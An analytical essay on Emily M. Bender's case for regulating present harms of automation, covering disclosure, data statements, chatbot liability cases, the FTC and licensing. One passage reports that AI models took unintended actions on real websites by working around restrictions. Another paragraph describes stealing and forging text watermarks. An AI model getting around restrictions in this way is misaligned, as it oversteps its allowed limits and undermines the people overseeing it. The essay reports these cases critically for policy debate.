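# Emily M. Bender on AI regulation and accountability

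## Why Bender wants regulation to address present harms

Emily M. Bender advises lawmakers to protect people's rights against the damage that automated systems already do, and to stop making policy around the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. She is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who specialises in computational linguistics. She became a prominent critic of the AI industry with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell. The "parrots" are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which Bender and her co-authors argue string likely words together without understanding them. She testified before Congress in 2023, and in 2025 she published a book, *The AI Con*, with the sociologist Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

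Bender's policy views are spread across many sources. *Media*, her list of her public work, includes op-eds (many written with Hanna), interviews, presentations to policymakers, a newsletter and a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. The most careful statement is *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), which she gave to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on 18 October 2023. The podcast is the least careful source because she and Hanna react to video clips and make jokes, so remarks there deserve less weight than her written testimony.

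### "Automation" in place of "AI"

Bender told the subcommittees that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that confuses the discussion. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, whose authors needed one attractive label for a set of unrelated research problems. The label now covers software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays chess, matches photographs of faces or generates text. Bender objects that this lets salespeople use the success of one program to sell another. For example, an official who has seen a fluent chatbot may also trust a program marketed as able to spot criminals from their photographs.

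Bender prefers the word "automation" to "AI". The word is useful to legislators because it implies that someone is automating something. Her testimony lists seven questions to ask about any automated system. They work well for an example she mentions, software that helps decide which résumés deserve a closer look.

1. *What does the system automate?* The first cut. Software scores each application, and a recruiter reads only the top of the pile.
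2. *Who automates it, and why?* An employer with more applications than its recruiters can read, and a vendor with a product to sell.
3. *Who benefits?* The employer saves wages. Applicants gain only if the ranking is fairer or quicker than a tired recruiter.
4. *How well does it work for this use?* A vendor's general accuracy figure is no answer. The employer needs to know whether high scorers do the job well, and whether the software marks down equally good people from some groups.
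5. *Whom does it harm, and what recourse do they need?* A rejected applicant who never learns that software made the cut has no way to contest it.
6. *Who is accountable for how it functions?* The vendor can point to the employer's settings and the employer to the vendor's model, unless a rule names one of them.
7. *Which regulations already apply?* Laws against discrimination in hiring bind an employer whatever tool it uses.

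Nobody has to settle whether the software is intelligent in order to answer any of these.

Bender's vocabulary fits large language models poorly, though. She insists in her encyclopedia article that the products labeled AI are separate, purpose-built systems. That is true enough of a chess program or a face matcher, but the same language model can translate, write code and rank résumés, and her own testimony discusses using ChatGPT for the first two. An employer who uses such a model to screen applications can answer her first question, while the company that trains it has no single answer. Her questions therefore apply much better to the use of a system than to its development.

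### The harms she lists

The testimony names seven kinds of harm. Synthetic media (text, images, audio or video from a generative system) pollute the supply of information. Automated systems reproduce discriminatory patterns in advertising, search results, and decisions about housing, jobs and criminal justice. Companies exploit workers and take data without permission to build the systems, and they use a great deal of energy and water. Institutions use automation to watch citizens, migrants, workers and prisoners. Public bodies use it to cut people's support, or substitute synthetic text for health care and teaching. Employers turn skilled jobs into precarious gig work.

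Bender gives a source for each item, but the sources differ in strength. She cites a 2013 study of advertising by Latanya Sweeney, who documented online ads that suggested a criminal history next to names associated with Black Americans. Her source for environmental harm is a newspaper article. She doesn't say which harms are largest, which a regulator with a limited staff would want to know.

Three years later, her priorities had hardly changed. On 19 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic began trading on the stock market, and KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported her response. She said regulators should attend to harms to the environment, labour, education and health care, and should listen to people who live near data centres or whose boss thinks a machine can do their job. She feared the new money would buy influence over officials and steer them towards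 hypothetical dangers.

### The argument, premise by premise

Her case for this order of priorities has roughly the following shape:

1. The harms of automation come from choices that people and companies make.
2. Talk of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, locates the danger in the machine and draws attention away from those harms.
3. So regulation should secure people's rights against present harms.

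Her encyclopedia article illustrates the first premise with an example from Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, with the stated aim of avoiding corruption. Bender argues that such decisions almost certainly require judgment, and that officials who substitute the program's output for their own judgment are shirking the duty voters gave them. The officials are still choosing to hand over the decision, but that choice is now harder to see.

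The testimony's second premise contains two separate charges against existential-risk talk. It is a "deflection" because it locates the potential for harm in the technology and leaves out the people who build and use it, and a "distraction" because it draws lawmakers' attention to imaginary scenarios. Hanna and Bender had made both charges two months earlier in a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They had in mind a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of industry leaders had signed that year, and the voluntary promises that AI executives had made to President Biden. In their view, company laboratories support this posture with poor science and so misdirect regulators.

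In 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about dangerous products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She said the companies want people to focus on a machine that might destroy humanity and forget environmental destruction and exploited labour.

The charge of deflection has some independent support. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines an alarming episode from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about a model's training and failures. OpenAI's version omitted the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, which makes the model seem to have acted alone.

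But people who worry about extinction can still hold AI companies accountable. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the subject, where he regretted that there had been no pause in AI development and no international treaty, both of which would make demands on companies and governments. Bender partly concedes this in Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), a podcast episode about the event. She said that one panellist does sound as if he places some accountability with the tech companies, and she counted this as part of what makes the message insidious. Some talk of extinction does deflect blame, but some of it blames the same companies Bender does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such talk deflects blame by its nature.

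Bender's case for regulating present harms also doesn't depend on all her premises. If automated hiring discriminates, that is reason enough to regulate it, whatever anyone believes about extinction. She needs the second premise only for the further claim that lawmakers should leave existential risk alone.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction, citing Hanna and Bender's essay as a source of it. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophe. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control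 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third study, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

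One result weakly supports Bender's view. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, found a statistically insignificant difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, so the drop in the second study was probably noise.

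Some readers have overstated what the study shows. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the existential-risk side, treats it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes concluded more cautiously, in a University of Zurich announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading five headlines, but Hanna and Bender wrote about regulators. Senators have time for only a limited number of hearings, even if survey respondents can worry about many problems at once.

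The evidence on legislators is thin, and Bender's own example is weak. She recalled on the podcast that one of the nine AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer convened dealt entirely with existential risk. The other eight were on other topics. She and Hanna have since criticised the Democratic leadership. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) accuse top Democrats of answering voters' rejection of data centres by moving closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" campaigners. Refuting this claim about where political effort goes would take a study of hearings, bills and agency budgets, not a survey of the public.

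Bender's priorities have support from an unexpected source. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations want to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction.

### The dispute over capability

The second premise rests on Bender's claim that chatbots cannot reason. If they cannot, then stories in which their successors outwit humanity are fantasy, and regulators should not spend time on them. In 2023, she explained the claim to the subcommittees by comparing ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball. The toy gives stock answers such as "Signs point to yes", and people soon learn to ask it only yes-or-no questions so that the answers make sense. She said that ChatGPT continues a string of words with likely next words, and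 that users similarly phrase the string so that the continuation reads like an answer. The Scientific American essay repeats the comparison and denies that language models have any ability to reason.

Bender has used the toy to make two different points. In the testimony, it illustrates how readers supply the meaning of a model's output. By November 2024, she was using it to make a claim about reliability. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reported her saying in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". The first point might well hold for a very accurate system, but such a system cannot be right just by chance.

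Results in mathematics have since refuted the claim about chance. De Toffoli and Duede describe the events of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September and published hundreds of further solutions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's models. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026) responded with *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic title that some readers took literally. Chance could not produce 17.4 million valid lines. De Toffoli and Duede are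 also unhappy with the result, but their complaint is that a proof should give people understanding, not that the AI got lucky.

Bender's encyclopedia article, which she completed in January 2026, before these results, offers a partial reply. She argues that claims of "reasoning" extrapolate from scores on finite test sets, and that testers may be reading reasoning into a model of word sequences. The first point does not apply to open problems, which have no answer key. The second can still hold if one says that the model proposes sequences, a checker discards the bad ones, and none of this counts as reasoning. That may be right, but a regulator then cannot judge what a system can do by whether it "reasons."

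A better argument for her supporters is that success in mathematics is weak evidence that software ranks résumés well. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects false steps. No comparable program exists for decisions about hiring or benefits, so a fluently worded mistake can go undetected.

AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, raise a related difficulty. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction. On the podcast that May, Bender had described agents as text machines that people had "hooked up to other software", resulting in "random actions". Hanna added that the hooks people provide and the control they give up are what matter. "Random" is the wrong word for getting around an obstacle to finish a task, but the rest of Bender's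 description is accurate, because people at the company had connected the models to the live internet.

Most of what Bender asks of lawmakers still applies as AI becomes more capable. Her testimony ends with five requirements, including disclosure, accountability and recourse. She argues for accountability because a computer program cannot take responsibility, which is as true of a program that proves theorems as of one that produces nonsense. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar demand, though its concern is with capable systems. The association's members object that no human can claim responsibility for the proof, and they call for democratic oversight of AI companies because the systems have become instruments of power. Several of the harms on Bender's list also get worse as the technology improves.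 More accurate face recognition makes surveillance more effective, and employers can replace more people with software that does the job.

Bender's dismissal of catastrophic risk does depend on her view of AI's capability. The proofs and the incidents remove her main reason for ruling out extinction in advance, though they do not show that it is likely or even a serious possibility. She also objects to an international treaty because nuclear agreements bind governments over their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would have them promise to regulate companies. This objection does not depend on AI's capability, but it is not strong, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its members to prohibit private parties from making chemical weapons.

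Bender's warning against synthetic text in health care and education depends only partly on the quality of the output. She is also concerned about the loss of human contact and decent jobs, which better software would not prevent. Where her warning does assume that the output is bad, her own fourth question, how well the automation works in the use at hand, is a better guide than the Magic 8 Ball comparison.

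## What Bender would require by law

Bender ended her 2023 testimony by listing five things that effective regulation would include. People should know when they are dealing with automation or synthetic media. They should be able to find out what data a system was trained on and how well it performs. An identifiable person or organisation should be accountable for its output. Anyone harmed by an automated system should have recourse. And the federal government should fund research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society.

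Bender's list is about a page long, and she names no agency, penalty or threshold in it. Her academic work adds a lot of detail about training data but little about the other requirements.

### Labels and watermarks

Bender says we should "always know" when we encounter synthetic media and when automated pattern matching has played a part in a decision about us. Disclosure about decisions is easier to write into law, because an employer that ranks résumés with software knows it does so and can tell applicants on the form. Disclosure is harder for synthetic text, because someone can paste a chatbot's answer into an email or a product review without the label.

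"Always" is also very broad. In *ChatGP-why*, her lecture slides from that September, Bender (2023) lists autocorrect, grammar checking and machine translation among the things language models are good for. An email doesn't need a warning just because a program corrected its grammar. Bender also asks in the slides for a clear indication of synthetic text, "especially" where nobody has vetted it thoroughly. That suggests a workable distinction between raw output and text that a person has checked and adopted.

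She doesn't say who would have to apply the label. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, gives a fuller philosophical case for labelling and puts the duty on social media platforms.

Bender's slides also mention watermarking, which is meant to survive copying. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme in which the program uses each word as a key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the model more likely to choose a green word next. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the sorting rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A passage with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations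 above that, which would happen by chance roughly once in a hundred million passages.

The pattern weakens when someone rewrites the text. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough of the pattern to strip or forge a watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery is a particular problem for Bender's purposes because it lets someone falsely attribute a text to a company whose model never produced it. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can switch the watermark off.

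Sharadin (2023) argues that a watermarking law is unenforceable if nobody can tell unmarked synthetic text from human writing. That premise has weakened. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), tested commercial detectors that need no watermark, and the best of them made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer. Regulators enforcing a labelling law could therefore probably catch a company that publishes hundreds of unlabelled synthetic articles, though they would miss many two-line fake reviews. Bender's complaint is that synthetic text pollutes the information supply, so catching the bulk producers would matter a good deal to her.

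### What a data statement contains

Bender's most developed proposal is that a language dataset used for training should come with a document describing whose language it contains, who labelled it and why it was collected (Bender and Friedman, 2018, *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*). Language software tends to work best for people who resemble those in its data, and a buyer cannot tell who those people are without such a document.

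The format has changed with use. *Data Statements* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2023) describes a 2020 workshop where 38 people from 16 countries drafted statements for their own datasets and reported where the instructions didn't work. Version 2 followed in 2021. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It has 17 fields and also serves as a planning tool, so that dataset creators make the choices it documents before they collect any data.

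Here is a shortened statement for an invented dataset, which a hospital chain has built to train résumé-ranking software of the kind discussed earlier.

| Field | What it records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Title, version, creators | Northfield Applications 1.0, Northfield Hospitals hiring team, 2026 |
| Curation rationale | Purpose and choice of texts | 8,000 cover letters for nursing-assistant jobs, 2019–2023, to train ranking software |
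| Language varieties | Languages and dialects | US English (en-US), including letters by second-language writers |
| Language user demographic | Who wrote the texts | Ages 18–64; 35% report a first language other than English; race unknown |
| Annotator demographic | Who labelled the texts | Six recruiters, all with English as a first language, who scored letters from 1 to 5 |
| Text characteristics | Setting, genre, audience | Formal, edited letters to an employer |
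| Preprocessing | Changes to the raw data | Team removed names and addresses, kept original spelling |
| Limitations | Known weaknesses | One employer, one type of job; nobody has compared scores with later job performance |
| Distribution | Who can get the data | Letters private, statement public |

An investigator can spot two problems here without running the software. Recruiters who grew up speaking English scored letters from many people who didn't, so the software may learn to penalise unidiomatic English, even though idiomatic English matters little for much of a nursing assistant's work. The scores also record recruiters' opinions of the letters, which may have nothing to do with how well the writers did the job. A regulator can use both facts to decide what to test, though neither proves discrimination. Even the entry "race unknown" is useful, and McMillan-Major and Bender tell authors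 to state such gaps explicitly.

Bender also wants systems' performance to be disclosed. In her testimony, she cites model cards, which are short reports on how a model performs for different groups and uses. In her lecture slides, she adds that developers should test software for its intended use and that the version should be stable, so that it doesn't "change behind the scenes". If it does change, the public may be using a different system from the one a regulator tested.

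Hartzog, Richards and colleagues object in *Against AI Half Measures* that transparency alone does not produce accountability. A rejected Northfield applicant could read the statement, see exactly what was wrong and still have no way to change the result. Drawing on work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, they add that disclosure burdens individuals, who have to find the information and work out what it means. They want enforceable duties of care and loyalty, outright bans and a right for individuals to sue.

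This objection mostly doesn't defeat Bender's proposals, because she asks for accountability and recourse as well as disclosure. She and her colleagues write that documentation "is not a panacea", and Hartzog and colleagues also support transparency as part of a larger set of measures. But a statute would have to specify what happens to a company that publishes a damning data statement and keeps selling the product, and Bender hasn't said what should happen in that case.

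### Documentation debt

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and her three co-authors go beyond disclosure and propose a limit on data collection. They use "documentation debt" to mean having a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. To avoid this, they recommend that dataset creators budget for documentation at the planning stage and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

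They argue for this by disputing that a huge sample of the web represents everyone. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The makers of another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, removed any page containing one of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also suppress pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Testing the finished model can't reliably catch the resulting bias, because testers find bias only against the groups they think to check, so developers need to record their choices about data from the start.

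Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A full-time reader at 250 words a minute gets through about 30 million words a year, so reading everything would take over 350,000 years of work. If "thoroughly documented" means that somebody has looked at every text, the rule would ban all the leading language models, including those behind this year's mathematical proofs. Bender might accept such a ban, but most legislators would not.

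The phrase can mean something less demanding. In their 2024 guide, McMillan-Major and Bender say that an account of which texts were included, and why, can be especially important for datasets "too large to thoroughly inspect by hand". Some missing documentation can also be supplied later. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus after its release and found unexpected quantities of patents and machine-generated text. They also confirmed that the word filter disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. They could do this because they had access to the data, so secrecy looks like a bigger obstacle for a regulator than size. Bender didn't ask Congress to cap data collection, so the phrase is best read as advice to researchers.

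Companies often defend the secrecy as protection for trade secrets. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, training data is among the areas where companies are most opaque. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed between the two editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Within the 2025 edition, where every company was scored on the same criteria, IBM scored 95, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

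IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell models, but IBM does not make the most capable models, and a company that does may have more to lose from disclosure. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, which is a good argument for Bender's view that disclosure should be compulsory. The 2024 guide offers a partial compromise in which companies publish the statement even where the data must stay private. This would protect the data, but a company may also want to hide its list of sources from competitors and from copyright owners who might sue.

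### Who answers for the output

Bender told the subcommittees that computer programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility", citing the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. She doesn't develop the point there, but her testimony and slides together suggest an argument. When a person tells you something, they vouch for it, so you can ask how they know and blame them if they were careless. ChatGPT produces text without vouching for it, but readers can't help imagining an author and treat the text as if somebody meant it. Synthetic text can therefore enter a conversation without anyone being responsible for it, so the law has to make someone responsible.

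Accountability in this sense is broader than liability, which is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty. A company can be accountable by explaining an error, correcting it and answering to a regulator, without owing anyone money. Bender asks that it be clear "which person, corporation or other organization" answers for any harm, and she rarely asks for more than that.

That leaves a legislature with two hard choices. It has to decide whether responsibility falls on the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it into use or the user who typed the prompt. It also has to choose a standard of liability. Under negligence, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability for defective products, the seller pays for harm that a defect causes, even if the seller was careful.

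### The chatbot cases

Bender also said in 2023 that "no one is actually accountable" for synthetic media. As a description of the law, this was too strong. Four months later, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed that a company can be held accountable for its chatbot's answers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

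Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

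Moffatt fits Bender's principle closely, though it isn't her example. She doesn't mention it in either of two 2025 interviews about *The AI Con*, one with GeekWire and one with Hendrix, *Taking on the AI Con* (2025). Rivers held the deployer responsible on an ordinary negligence standard, without needing to know how the chatbot worked. But his decision does not bind other courts, and it does not address what a developer owes.

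The case also shows why Bender treats recourse as a separate requirement. She argues that automated systems spread harm at scale and are inflexible, whereas humane treatment requires discretion. That suggests a person should have the power to overrule the machine. She and Hanna told GeekWire that people should be able to get automated decisions corrected without delay. Moffatt waited 15 months even though he had a screenshot. A job applicant with a low hidden score has nothing to show a tribunal, so recourse also depends on disclosure.

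Disclosure can also work against accountability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that output could be wrong. The judge also found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that Walters had not shown negligence and that he had no damages to recover. A label reading "this may be false" roughly meets Bender's first requirement but helps the company avoid her third. To secure both, she would need a rule on when a warning is not a defence.

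Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech that users had a right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, writing that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas in the conversations, and she allowed the company to keep invoking its users' rights.

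Bender's account of language supports Garcia here. If speech requires someone who means something by it, raw chatbot output isn't speech. But Bender also insists that there are people behind every automated system, so a defence lawyer could reply that those people express themselves through how they design a chatbot to talk. Her account also doesn't rule out a listener's right to receive the words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

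A company may also become insolvent before the people it has harmed collect anything. In a US bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral. A rich co-defendant such as Google can sometimes cover what the company can't pay, and lawmakers could require insurance, which isn't among Bender's five requirements. Even then, compensation comes after the harm and can't undo a death.

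### Rules that apply before the harm

*The AI Con* goes further than Bender's testimony to Congress, whose five requirements included neither bans nor a burden of proof on companies. In a *CBR* review of the book's last chapter, Mulvihill (2026) lists three principles that Bender and Hanna endorse: enforce existing laws without exempting AI, ban unacceptable uses with bright-line rules, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. The same three appear in Accountable Tech's 2023 *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, which is probably where Bender and Hanna got them.

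Putting the burden of proof on companies would address much of the insolvency problem. Character.AI would have had to show that its companions were safe for 14-year-olds before any 14-year-old used them. That is reasonable to ask about a particular product and group of users, but it is much less clear what would count as proof for a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of purposes its developer never planned. Somebody would also have to judge the proof before release. That comes close to licensing, and Bender opposes the industry-backed versions of that policy.

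Whoever judges it will need to know which harms to look for, so Bender's request for research funding matters, though she gives no budget. She argues that the expertise lies in fields that study social structures and the human condition. Engineers can measure how often a benefits system makes mistakes, but finding out what happens to claimants when caseworkers stop questioning its output takes a different kind of research. Such research could at least help rank the harms on her list.

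Bender's slides also include the phrase "insist on labor rights", with no detail. In 2025, she told Hendrix that laws protecting workers' right to organise are "a really important kind of AI regulation". Hanna gave examples, including the Writers Guild of America, which won contract terms on generative AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Such a contract can keep a system out of a workplace before it does damage, even if Congress doesn't act.

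Collective bargaining has limited reach, as Hanna acknowledged, because few American workers belong to unions. One harm on Bender's list, the conversion of skilled jobs into gig work, limits it further, because the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on organising, excludes independent contractors. Employers who turn staff into contractors therefore remove their right to bargain over the software, unless Congress extends the law to cover contractors.

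## Existing agencies, licensing and company promises

Bender wants officials to use several existing bodies of law, including labour law, against AI companies. One of the steps she recommends in her 2023 lecture slides is to "apply existing regulation vigorously". She adds that there is no "AI loophole", as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has said.

She links to a joint statement that the FTC issued in April 2023 with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The four agencies pledged to enforce existing laws against automated systems, and they created no new duties. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a bank to give reasons when it refuses someone a loan, even if a program made the decision.

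The FTC has the broadest powers of the four, because it enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test is specific to any technology. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, said in a speech that month that "there is no AI carve out", according to MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*. He compared AI companies that think otherwise to the start-ups that used to insist they were tech companies, not taxi or hotel businesses.

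### The FTC before and after January 2025

In January 2025, Bender praised the FTC under its chair, Lina Khan, as an example of "what a functioning regulatory body looks like". She singled out its case against accessiBe, a company that sold an AI-powered plug-in for websites. Blind people often use software that reads a page aloud, which works only if the page's code labels its buttons and images properly. accessiBe advertised that its plug-in could make any website meet the standard accessibility guidelines. The FTC alleged that the plug-in could not do this, and that the company had also passed off paid reviews as independent. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its plug-in could make websites meet the guidelines.

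The case suits Bender's approach because the FTC only had to compare the advertisement with the product and didn't need a theory of what AI is. But to prove deception, the FTC must show a misleading claim or omission. If a company promises little and sells a harmful product, the FTC has to prove unfairness, which is harder. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

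Khan left that month, and the agency's record since then is mixed. Under her successor, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC made the accessiBe order final and demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots. But in December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing assistant it had accused of letting subscribers generate fake reviews in bulk. It said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Wired reported that the FTC had also removed several Khan-era posts about AI from its website, including the one Bender had praised. Legal challenges to biased hiring software usually argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

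A law without an AI loophole does little good if officials choose not to enforce it, so Bender's reliance on existing agencies is riskier than it looked in 2023. But a new AI agency would not obviously be safer, because the same president would appoint its leaders.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a different objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that Congress has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other industries, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they patch old code and so make every later change harder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition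 and personal data.

Existing law does have gaps, as Bender's own proposals show. No general federal law makes a company publish what is in its training data, so her disclosure requirements need new legislation. People still disagree about who should enforce it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the tech industry, notes that Congress would have to define a new agency's jurisdiction and perhaps move work out of existing ones. That could take years, but the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart have in mind would also cover search engines, app stores and data brokers, which no existing regulator oversees as a whole.

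### Altman's licensing proposal

Existing agencies also tend to act late. The AI Now Institute notes that investigations often begin with bad press, a whistleblower or an outside audit. By then, somebody has usually suffered harm. Under licensing, a company needs government permission before it develops or releases certain models.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI systems above some level of capability and withdraw the licence of any company that broke the agency's safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself, and outside experts would audit the results.

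Bender's best-known remark from that week was about a dinner on the evening before the hearing, where Altman showed ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House. She told CNN it was "very very bad" that the head of a company facing regulation got to "present a magic show to the regulators", as Fung (2023) reported in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*. That objection would apply whatever Altman had proposed. In the same article, Gary Marcus, another critic of AI hype, warned that the industry could come to control a new agency, though he still favoured creating one.

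The following month, in a tweet quoted in CNBC's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), she objected that an "FDA for AI", an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, treats AI as something to regulate "separately from other things". But she fully agreed that companies shouldn't deploy these systems "without some kind of certification process first". She wanted the process to depend on what a system is for, and existing agencies to keep their jurisdiction "and assert it".

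So Bender accepts requiring permission in advance, but she disagrees with Altman about what should need it and who should grant it. Suppose a company adapts one language model to suggest diagnoses, screen mortgage applications and voice a character in a video game. A single agency would examine the model under Altman's plan, while under Bender's the FDA would examine the diagnostic tool, financial regulators would examine the mortgage tool, and the game might need no certificate. Her version is better at catching ordinary failures because a medical regulator knows to check whether the diagnoses are as accurate for women as for men, which a general test of the model could easily miss.

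Bender's version is worse at catching dangers that don't belong to any sector. If a general model can help someone break into a power company's network, neither the FDA nor a banking regulator has a reason to examine it. Companion chatbots for teenagers don't have an obvious regulator either. Somebody would have to examine the general model as well as its uses, and Bender doesn't say in her tweet who that would be.

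### Licensing and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the regulator or rules meant to restrain it. The usual argument against licensing is that it encourages capture, because the agency depends on licence holders for information and staff, and because large companies can afford paperwork that ruins small ones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a version of this argument in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* and adds that dozens of existing agencies have the relevant expertise.

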